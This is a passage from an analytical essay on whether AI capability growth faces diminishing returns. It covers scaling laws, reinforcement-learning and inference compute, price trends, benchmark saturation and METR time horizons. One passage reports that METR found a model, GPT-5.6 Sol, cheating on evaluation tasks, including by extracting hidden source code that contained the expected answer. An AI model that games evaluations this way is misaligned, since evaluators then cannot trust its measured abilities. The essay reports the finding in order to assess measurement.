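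The reports may still have been right about pre-training. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 without training it to reason at length, scored 2.09 on Ho and colleagues' scale. That is 0.49 above GPT-4, released nearly two years earlier, or a gain of about 0.25 a year, less than half the overall trend. OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model from September 2024, scored slightly higher, at 2.16. OpenAI hasn't said how much compute GPT-4.5 used, so outsiders can't tell whether it fell short of a scaling law or followed one that requires much more compute for each further gain.

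The word "wall" was probably too strong even for pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) finds that more pre-training compute still improves models, although a growing share of progress comes from techniques applied afterwards. People who predicted slower gains from pre-training had a reasonable case, but those who predicted a plateau in AI assumed that developers would keep relying on pre-training compute.

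In the most recent of the four forecasts, *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (December 2025), Shukla fitted an S-shaped curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and concluded that each tenfold increase in compute would add only 1 to 2 percentage points. His more detailed figures are about 12 points per tenfold increase at 10^25 FLOP, 3 points at 10^26 and less than 1 beyond 10^27. He expected the next generation of models to be slightly better and cost far more.

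Shukla's curve is poorly supported, partly because he anchored it on only two models. He used 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula 0.34 is the exponent for model size and 0.154 is the exponent for compute. He also chose a curve that levels off near 95 per cent. Scores on any test must flatten as they approach the maximum, so the points gained per tenfold increase in compute may fall because few hard questions are left. In the ECI example above, the same half-unit gain in capability added 32 points in the middle of the scale and 4 near the top.

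The evidence so far suggests that Shukla may be right about MMLU-Pro but wrong about the next generation of models. METR assessed Anthropic and concluded that progress there has sped up since October 2025, and not because training compute grew faster. Shukla's claim about returns to compute alone is harder to test, because developers rarely disclose how much compute they used to train their newest models. He expected progress to shift to other methods, such as letting models use more computation when they answer.

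### Money, power and text

All four forecasters were right that each step required more resources than the last. Whether developers can keep up depends on how much money, electricity and text they can obtain. Suppose the largest training run costs $100 million, compute grows fourfold a year, and the efficiency of chips doubles every two years. The cost of the largest run then grows by a factor of 4/1.41, or 2.8, each year, reaching $18 billion after five years and more than $3 trillion after ten. Electricity use would grow at the same rate, unless efficiency improved faster. An industry that expects large profits can easily sustain such growth for five years, but hardly for ten.

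Bengio and colleagues report that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. They describe this as a bet that computing power will stay important, so it is better evidence of developers' expectations than of their future earnings. They consider it plausible that by 2030 progress will slow or plateau because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its current pace, or speed up sharply if AI begins to accelerate AI research. This range is too wide to give investors and governments much help in predicting when a plateau might come.

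Text may run short more abruptly than money. If developers increase model size and data equally, the text they need grows with the square root of compute, so fourfold annual growth in compute doubles the need for text each year. By one of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods, a model with 10 trillion parameters would be best trained on about 290 trillion tokens, roughly 200 times as many as Chinchilla. Another of their methods gives nearly five times that number. Training the model on 290 trillion tokens would take about 900 times GPT-4's compute, which fourfold annual growth would reach about five years after GPT-4. The scaling formula assumes that most text is new, and even Chinchilla's training went through Wikipedia more than three times.

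The formula also gives a rough estimate of what would happen if developers could find only 30 trillion tokens of useful text. The third term would stay at 0.07 however large the model became, so the loss could never fall below 1.76. With compute split optimally between model size and text, a model trained on that much text would use about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, twice GPT-4's compute. Making the model larger could lower the loss by at most another 0.06. Pre-training would plateau, and a forecaster could calculate this from the supply of text, though not from a graph of past losses. Developers could escape the plateau with better text or with methods that learn more from each token.

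A shortage of money or power would have a milder effect on capabilities. Ho and colleagues estimate that if training compute stopped growing, better algorithms alone would still add about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5). At 0.3 units, progress would fall to a little over half its recent pace. Progress could slow further if researchers need more compute to find better algorithms, a question that Whitfill and Wu's data on AI companies left open.

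## Reinforcement learning and inference: moving to a new input

Since late 2024, developers have relied on compute for reinforcement learning (RL) and inference as well as for pre-training. Inference compute lets a model reason at length before it answers. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Both inputs started small, so developers could multiply them many times before the cost became a problem.

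### Why a new input starts out cheap

Suppose each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points to a model's score, and a developer starts with RL compute at 1 per cent of pre-training compute. The table extends an example that Ord's October 2025 essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, uses to explain the early gains.

| RL compute as a share of pre-training | Total training compute (pre-training = 1) | Growth in the total from the row above |
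|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.09 times |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2 times |

Each step adds the same number of points, but the first raises total compute by 9 per cent and the last multiplies it by nine. Returns to RL compute diminish throughout the table, but the developer hardly notices in the top rows because pre-training makes up nearly all of the total. Like West's farmer, the developer switches to a new input because the next unit of compute does more there than in the old one.

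*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with RL compute equal to 3.75 per cent of its pre-training compute, and that OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1.

### Predicting a reinforcement-learning run

Khatri and colleagues wanted to know whether the early part of an RL run predicts the rest. They trained language models on mathematics problems with checkable answers, and every 100 training steps they tested the model on 1,000 problems they had held back. They fitted the results with

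R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R is the share of correct attempts after an amount C of RL compute, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

This curve is S-shaped, with a slow start, when plotted against the logarithm of compute. On a linear scale, with B equal to 1, there is no slow start, and every extra hour adds less than the one before. A manager following Foster's advice to wait for the inflection point would therefore get different answers depending on which axis they used.

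The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). Most used a model with 8 billion parameters and ran for up to 16,000 GPU-hours, but the longest ran for 100,000. From the first 50,000 GPU-hours of that run, the formula predicted a pass-rate ceiling of 0.645, and the actual rate levelled off near 0.65. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 45,000.

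The choice of formula mattered a great deal. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the same 50,000 hours of data, starting at 1,500 hours, it predicted a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean that the model eventually solved everything. Starting at 5,000 hours lowered the prediction to 0.74. They chose the S-curve partly because it worked better on runs like these, so its success is less impressive than if they had picked it in advance. The forecasts also covered only a doubling or tripling of compute, whereas RL compute increased more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

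Each forecast applies to one model, one set of training problems and one training recipe. Changing the recipe could move the ceiling. In an early version, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Learning from more attempts at each step, allowing longer chains of reasoning and changing the loss function, the formula that turns scores into changes to the model, also raised it. Other changes, such as averaging the loss across answers differently and scheduling work so that chips were idle for less time, mostly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling. The larger model surpassed the smaller one's final performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

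This division isn't fixed. When the researchers combined their best choices into one recipe and reversed them one at a time, the ceiling barely changed, and most of the differences were in speed. In that recipe, even the precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped the larger one.

A recipe with a higher ceiling can improve more slowly at first. The next table uses invented numbers to compare two recipes that both start at 0.25, with B equal to 1. The fast recipe has a ceiling of 0.55 and reaches half its gain after 1,000 GPU-hours. The slow one has a ceiling of 0.65 and reaches half its gain after 4,000.

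| GPU-hours | Fast recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 4,000 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| 16,000 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 64,000 | 0.55 | 0.63 |

The curves cross at 8,000 hours, so a developer who compared scores after 4,000 would choose the wrong recipe. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on answer length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model likewise learned more slowly at first but ended up better.

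### A straight line on a logarithmic axis

OpenAI announced o1 with a two-panel chart of its scores on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school pupils. One panel plotted scores against RL compute and the other against inference compute, and in both the scores rose in a roughly straight line. The compute axes were logarithmic, so equal distances represented equal multiples. OpenAI left the numbers off these axes, but Ord worked out from the spacing that each covered about a hundredfold increase. Over that range of inference compute, the score rose from roughly 20 to 80 per cent.

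The compute needed for each further point rises steeply along a straight line on such a chart, even though the line looks like steady progress. If a gain of 60 points takes a hundredfold increase in compute, every 10 points multiply the compute by 100^(1/6), or about 2.15.

| Score | Compute per problem | Extra compute for the last 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | |
| 30% | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 40% | 4.6 | 2.5 |
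| 50% | 10 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 22 | 12 |
| 70% | 46 | 25 |
| 80% | 100 | 54 |

More than half of the compute at 80 per cent goes on the last 10 points. Whether those points are worth buying depends on the value of a correct answer. Let x be the compute per problem, c the cost of one unit of it and V the value of a correct answer, and suppose a wrong answer does no harm. The expected net gain is

V (0.2 + 0.3 log₁₀ x) − c x,

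which is largest at x* = 0.13 V/c. A user should therefore spend about 13 per cent of what a correct answer is worth. If the cheapest attempt costs 10 cents and a correct answer is worth $10, she should spend $1.30 and accept a score of 53 per cent. At $50 an answer, she should spend $6.50 and would get 74 per cent. The same chart leads to different stopping points for someone checking homework and someone designing a bridge.

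Ord finds a similar climb from 20 to 80 per cent in several other combinations of model and benchmark, including with Anthropic's first reasoning model. Some combinations level off below 80 per cent or have a shallower slope.

### How poorly reinforcement learning scales

In the other panel of the o1 chart, a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised the score only from about 33 to 66 per cent. Ord reads this as half the slope of the inference line, so climbing from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times as much RL compute, compared with 100 times as much inference compute. A later OpenAI chart covering o1 and o3 is roughly consistent with this, showing the score on a version of AIME rising from about 26 to 88 per cent as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

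Ord then compares RL with pre-training. He cites two estimates that a hundredfold increase in training compute, about one generation of GPT models, gives the same improvement as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute as inference does, matching one generation would take a million times as much RL compute. xAI's Grok 4 already used about as much compute for RL as for pre-training. Ord calculates that a millionfold increase from there would mean replacing every chip in the data centre with five more data centres and then using five years of the world's electricity.

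Small misreadings of the chart change these numbers a lot. If the rise is 33 points per hundredfold increase rather than 30, the climb from 20 to 80 takes a 4,300-fold increase instead of 10,000-fold, and the million falls to about 280,000. That is still far too much compute for anyone to buy, so Ord's conclusion doesn't depend on the chart's exact slope.

Ord's argument depends on the slope staying roughly the same. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord had few data points and an unlabelled axis, and that better training methods can make the line steeper. On Khatri and colleagues' benchmark, their recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, an earlier method, though with far less compute than OpenAI used. If OpenAI doubled its slope, climbing from 20 to 80 would take a hundredfold increase in RL compute, the same increase as for inference. Epoch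 AI thinks OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL while it was such a small part of its costs. RL can also teach a model tasks that it could not do with any amount of inference compute, which a comparison of slopes on one benchmark leaves out.

Khatri and colleagues' results are also less encouraging because their curves flatten for a fixed model and set of problems, whereas Ord extends a straight line. To keep the line straight, a developer would probably have to keep changing the model, the problems or the training recipe.

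### Paying once or paying every time

RL can be worth the money even though it scales poorly, because a developer pays for training once but pays for inference every time someone uses the model. Ord estimates that a tenfold increase in RL compute gives about the same improvement as tripling inference compute. Suppose a company has spent $100 million on RL for a model and spends $1 billion a year running it. Increasing RL tenfold costs an extra $900 million once, while tripling inference costs an extra $2 billion every year, so RL is cheaper. The next tenfold increase in RL costs an extra $9 billion. If inference still costs $1 billion a year, that increase is cheaper than tripling inference only if the company uses the model for more than four and a half years.

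So far, much of the improvement has come from inference, which developers pay for each time a model is used. Ord argues that most of the gain from the first reasoning models came from longer chains of reasoning, which RL had made useful. In one example, the chains were about 30 times longer. In October 2025 he thought that developers could afford one more tenfold increase in RL compute, and that the cheap gains would end after that. Further gains from these methods would then come mainly from inference.

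Writing in 2026, Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He didn't expect it that year because there was still some room for more RL and developers were about to get a large amount of new computing power. He also expected that the slowdown wouldn't show on some benchmarks, because scores that ignore cost keep rising as developers spend more on each answer. METR's evidence that progress at Anthropic has accelerated since late 2025 doesn't test this forecast, which is about 2027 onwards.

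Epoch AI replies that high inference costs may not last, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. Developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones and teach models to reason more briefly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27 per cent in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, though each token cost around three times as much. The total cost therefore fell by a factor of three in eight months, or about five a year. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that costs generally fall by a factor of five to ten a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

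Epoch AI adds that the fall may slow, because very small models may never do some kinds of work well. Small models that imitate large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, so the fall may be slower for real work. Epoch AI also expects a shortage of computing power, which would raise the price of access to the best models.

Part of the rise in spending may reflect longer tasks rather than diminishing returns. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that models now attempt longer jobs, which take more compute even if the model works just as efficiently. It estimates that leading models complete tasks at the limit of their ability, where they succeed half the time, for about 3 per cent of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen. If a person would charge $1,000 for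 a task, the model's work would cost about $30. The employer also has to find and redo the failures, which could easily cost more than $30, but the estimate is good evidence that compute prices alone do not yet rule out using AI for such tasks.

### What has happened to prices

Two price studies help to test Epoch AI's reply. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest available price per token. They then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. Their main results cover good-value models, which are those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

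| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost, good-value models | 90% range | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 5.3 times | 2.4–11.5 | 3.8 times |
| AIME | 11.7 times | 5.3–25.9 | 7.0 times |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.7–32.2 | 1.6 times |

The programming estimate uses only 13 data points, and its range includes the possibility that cost rose. On GPQA Diamond, cost fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of scores but by a factor of 1.7 for the lowest, so a single rate for "the price of AI" hides large differences.

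Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, though this estimate rests on only five to seven models per benchmark. This cost can rise even while the price of a given capability falls. If that price falls tenfold but the next improvement needs a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. Epoch AI is therefore right that a user who waits will pay less, but so is Ord that a user who always wants the best model will pay more and more.

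Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much scores would have improved if cost had stayed the same. Among good-value models, adjusting for cost roughly halved the measured rate of progress on GPQA Diamond but reduced it much less on AIME and SWE-bench Verified. This is some evidence for Ord's view that higher spending can be mistaken for technical progress, though the strength of the evidence depends on the benchmark.

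Zhu (2026) found a much slower fall in *The Price of Intelligence*, using a different method. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale estimated from benchmark scores to measure how the price per token changed between January 2025 and July 2026 for models of equal capability. The main estimate is a fall of about 40 per cent a year, or a factor of 1.7, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent. Tracking the price of each individual model shows a fall of only 7 per cent, because companies seldom cut the price of an existing model, and buyers save when a company releases a better one at a similar price.

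Zhu's figure is hard to compare with Gundlach and colleagues' because Zhu averaged over every model on sale instead of tracking the cheapest, and counted tokens instead of completed tasks. A price per token overstates the savings if new models use more tokens for the same job and understates them if they use fewer, as GPT-5.2 did on FrontierMath. Prices also fell faster for more capable models. The lowest price per token fell by a factor of 1.6 a year for models above the middle of the January 2025 capability range, and by a factor of 2.3 for those above the cutoff for the top quarter.

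Zhu's estimate is also sensitive to the capability scale. Leaving out six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models, but it lowered the yearly fall from 40 to 29 per cent, and the range then included zero. The first version of the paper reported a fall in the price per completed task, but Zhu withdrew that result in the revised version. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to assume that each model had always used that many tokens.

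From January to July 2026, the capability-adjusted price per token did not fall. This is weak evidence that the savings are running out, because half of the decline happened in two months of 2025, and seven flat months are unremarkable when prices fall in steps. Epoch AI was still reporting a 13-fold yearly fall in September 2026. According to Zhu, that estimate tracks the cheapest way of reaching each level of performance since 2023, and Zhu's own data on tasks include too few of the same models to test it.

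A forecaster can be fairly confident that the cost of a given capability is falling, but not that it is falling tenfold a year. A $50,000 job would cost $50 after three years if the cost fell tenfold a year, but about $10,000 at Zhu's rate.

### Forecasting the next input

OpenAI's o1 had been public for two months when journalists reported smaller gains from pre-training in November 2024. OpenAI's chart showed scores still rising after a hundredfold increase in compute for reinforcement learning, and likewise for inference. A forecaster only had to notice an existing invention and judge how far developers would take it. The same was true of disk drives, where engineers were working on thin-film heads long before ferrite heads stopped improving.

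People can also read too much into a new input once they have noticed it. According to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, predicted dates for transformative AI moved earlier after the first reasoning models appeared. In the second half of 2025, the dates moved later than they had been before those models.

An input that nobody has demonstrated yet is much harder to forecast. The only new inputs between GPT-1 in 2018 and late 2026 were RL and inference, which arrived together and so count as one arrival in about eight years. If new inputs arrive at random at that rate, the chance of another within three years is 31 per cent. But a rate estimated from one arrival is very uncertain, and its 95 per cent range implies a chance anywhere from 1 to 88 per cent.

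Someone who forecasts a plateau from today's inputs is in effect assuming that no new input will turn up, and someone who extends the overall trend is assuming that one will turn up in time. A forecaster who can't narrow the range should make two forecasts, one with existing inputs and one with a new input, and say how likely she thinks each is. Averaging them would give a moderate slowdown that neither forecast implies. An electricity company deciding whether to build a power station for data centres should worry most about a plateau, while a government preparing for more capable AI should worry most about a new input that keeps progress going.

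Once a new input has arrived, it is easier to forecast when it will stop being cheap to scale up. If RL compute starts at 1 per cent of pre-training compute and grows tenfold every six months, it catches up after a year. OpenAI's RL compute probably grew about that fast, since Ord infers another tenfold increase between o3 and GPT-5, which came out eleven months after o1's announcement. By October 2025 he thought the leading companies were close to using as much compute for RL as for pre-training. In late 2024, someone who knew the starting share and growth rate could have predicted this to within a year or so, but OpenAI had published neither.

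## How the choice of metric hides or exaggerates diminishing returns

Most of the curves for reinforcement learning and inference plot test scores against compute, and their shape depends partly on what the score measures. The percentage of steps a model gets right may rise more and more slowly while the length of the tasks it can finish grows faster and faster.

### Scores that stop at 100 per cent

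When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 very hard mathematics problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the set with a corrected version of 43 problems. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released that September, solved 42 of the 43, or 98 per cent. The next model can solve only one more problem, however good it is. The two scores come from different versions of the set, so the corrections may account for part of the rise.

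As with MMLU-Pro, the score would flatten near the top even if models improved steadily. Suppose the odds of solving a problem (successes per failure) grew by the same percentage each month during the fourteen months in which the score rose from 5 to 98 per cent. The score would rise by 57 points in the first seven months and 36 in the next seven. If the odds kept growing at that rate for another seven months, the score would rise by only 2 points.

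The testing set-up also affects how much room for improvement a benchmark seems to leave. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions, and human testers solve nearly all of them. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard test, which removes the model's reasoning after every move, and 99.9 per cent when it could keep that reasoning. A forecaster who saw only the first score would think there was plenty of room for progress, even though the second is almost at the maximum.

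Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale for AI capability on which each unit means the same improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same increase in temperature. Without such a scale, a benchmark can show which of two models is better, but a flattening curve of scores is weak evidence that progress is slowing.

### Small errors and long tasks

In Sinha, Arun and colleagues' *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), the alternative to a percentage is the number of steps a model can complete without a mistake. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, it completes n steps with probability p^n. Setting this to one half gives

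n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 90 to 99 per cent adds 9 points, and raising it from 99 to 99.9 adds less than one, but each gain makes the task a system can complete half the time about ten times as long. When accuracy is close to 100 per cent, that length in steps is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

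The formula assumes that a model is as accurate on the hundredth step as on the first and never corrects a mistake. To test how models behave over many steps, Sinha and colleagues gave them a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so the model's failures came from errors in carrying out the steps.

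The researchers used open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet by the fifteenth turn, even the best model had less than a 50 per cent chance of having made no mistakes. At a constant 99 per cent accuracy, that chance would not have fallen below 50 per cent until turn 69. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although they had hardly any room to improve on a single step. Sinha and colleagues saw no sign that the benefit of larger size was shrinking, but with at most four sizes from each family, they didn't try to fit a scaling law.

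Accuracy fell as the task went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant error rate. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower on turn 100 than at the start, so length alone explains some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more mistakes, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when the earlier answers were correct, but inserted mistakes still lowered their accuracy.

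Reasoning models from one family, Qwen3, did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern in front of them, and because they work out each turn without seeing their earlier reasoning. For models that don't reason, removing old turns from the record also helped, but asking them to check their own answers helped only partly.

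In another test, models had to add up many numbers in a single turn. Without reasoning, even very large models failed beyond about six. The next table gives the most steps that each of several reasoning models could complete with at least 80 per cent success, and the accuracy per step that the formula implies.

| Model | Steps | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |
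| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |

GPT-5 completed eighteen times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but their scores on a test of single steps would differ by less than 0.2 percentage points.

These lengths don't measure how large a job a model can do. A short program could add the numbers perfectly without being able to do such a job, and Sinha and colleagues say that success on their task is necessary for long real-world tasks but not sufficient. The formula can also underestimate how many steps a model can complete, because people and models often repair mistakes. If a model makes an error on 1 per cent of steps and catches nine out of ten in time, its effective error rate is 0.1 per cent and it can complete 693 steps instead of 69.

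### A half-life for AI agents

METR tests AI agents (models that can use tools and take actions) on longer and more realistic tasks, mostly in software. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. For most tasks it times people directly, and for the rest it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. It then finds the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure as the model's 50 per cent time horizon. The horizon expresses difficulty in human time, and the agent usually finishes several times faster.

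Ord proposed a simple model of these results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, much as a radioactive material decays. The 50 per cent horizon h is then a half-life, and

chance of success on a task of length t = 2^(−t/h).

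Setting the chance of success to 0.8 gives t = 0.32h, so the 80 per cent horizon should be about a third of the 50 per cent horizon. The measured 80 per cent horizon was much shorter than that on METR's original tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent, a ratio of 0.09. The half-life model predicts 93 minutes at 80 per cent. For GPT-5, a forum comment by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18.

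Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant failure rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve and found that every model seemed to fail less often per minute as a task went on. If so, an agent that gets through the early part of a task has probably passed the period when it was most likely to fail.

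But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on each half of the tasks, with a half-life of 20 hours on one half and 20 minutes on the other. Across all the tasks, its 50 per cent horizon is 87 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon is 14 minutes, a ratio of 0.16. METR's tasks seem to be mixed in this way. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solves about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and never solves another third.

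Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve of success against task length cannot rule out a failure rate that rises during a task. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. If the failure rate is constant, an agent should be as likely to succeed on both of two attempts at a one-hour task as on one attempt at a comparable two-hour task, because the total risk is the same. Two successes on the short task should be less likely than one on the long task if the failure rate falls during a task, and more likely if it rises.

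In METR's data, Zhao found no clear sign of a falling failure rate for any model. For the five strongest models on METR's original tasks, the results suggested a rising one. Zhao also cites a study comparing the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on a single attempt with the length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts. The second length was about 2.4 times shorter, whereas a constant failure rate would make it four times shorter.

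These results depend on assumptions that nobody can check with METR's data, including that a long task is like a short one that continues. On METR's newer set of tasks, the evidence for a rising rate disappears if Zhao uses only tasks that people were timed on. Even if the pattern is real, it may arise because a task's difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a person needs, not because agents get worse as they work or compound their mistakes. That explanation seems somewhat more likely for recent models, since Qwen3's reasoning models were not misled by their own errors when adding numbers, though that is much simpler than METR's tasks.

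The choice between these models matters most to someone who needs high reliability. For Claude Opus 4.5, the half-life model gives a 99 per cent horizon of about 4 minutes, while METR's curve, extended from the horizons at 50 and 80 per cent, gives about 7 seconds. Ord concludes that horizons at 99 per cent, the reliability much useful work requires, are "deeply uncertain".

### METR's time horizons

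The next table gives four horizons measured by METR and, for each, the chance of success per minute of human work that a constant failure rate would imply. METR (2026) published the first three in January, and the fourth comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Implied success per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 82.0% |
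| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 98.9% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 99.9% |

The last column rises by 17 points in the first two years and by only 1 in the third, while the horizon grows 17-fold and then 12-fold over the same periods. METR corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026, so the last row isn't exactly comparable with the others, but the correction doesn't change the contrast between the columns.

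A metric can grow exponentially over time despite diminishing returns to compute if compute is also growing exponentially. Ord's figures from *The Scaling Paradox* imply that effective training compute, which includes better algorithms, grew about twelvefold a year. A horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold a year. The horizon would then be proportional to effective compute raised to the power ln 8 / ln 12, or about 0.84, so each further unit of compute would still add less than the last.

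METR's January data give a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, or about 17-fold growth a year. At that rate the exponent would be about 1.15, which would mean increasing returns to effective compute. Both exponents are probably too high, because developers also used much more inference compute over this period, and the twelvefold figure for effective compute doesn't include it.

The choice of tasks strongly affects the measured growth rate. METR's January update expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. The models had not changed, but the estimated doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89, which raises yearly growth from about 10-fold to 17-fold. METR also found similar exponential trends in other fields, such as self-driving and computer use, but with very different horizons.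 It expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several powers of ten.

The task set also limits what METR can measure, because METR needs tasks that the best models fail. METR had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had timed people on just 5 of them. Lee notes that the 95 per cent interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration could have been a statistical artefact. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

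A month later METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
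| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Compared with Claude Opus 4.6's figure of 12 hours four months earlier, the first row looks like a plateau and the last looks like a sudden leap. METR endorsed none of the three figures. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, partly from other test scores and partly from the long-term trend. That is a sensible way to judge one model, but because it relies partly on the trend, nobody can use the model as independent evidence that the trend continued.

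In November, METR published results from a set with longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports second-hand that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. The models did much worse where success depended on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

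Witkin had already raised this problem in *Against the METR graph*, objecting that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. He concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace many workers. That goes too far, because an agent that can't finish a well-specified task is unlikely to manage a vague one of the same length, so slow growth on METR's tasks would have been evidence against AI replacing many workers. Fast growth is harder to interpret, because it doesn't show how well agents do the work that METR's tasks leave out.

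METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed has a similar problem. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautions that the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period. The result also depends on which models are counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that the pace hasn't changed apart from one jump at Claude Mythos, but that this argument fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

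### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, estimates how often agents complete real research tasks inside the company without help. The first two rows below come from that update. The last two are rough estimates, made by treating the groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long and fitting the type of curve METR uses.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
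| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

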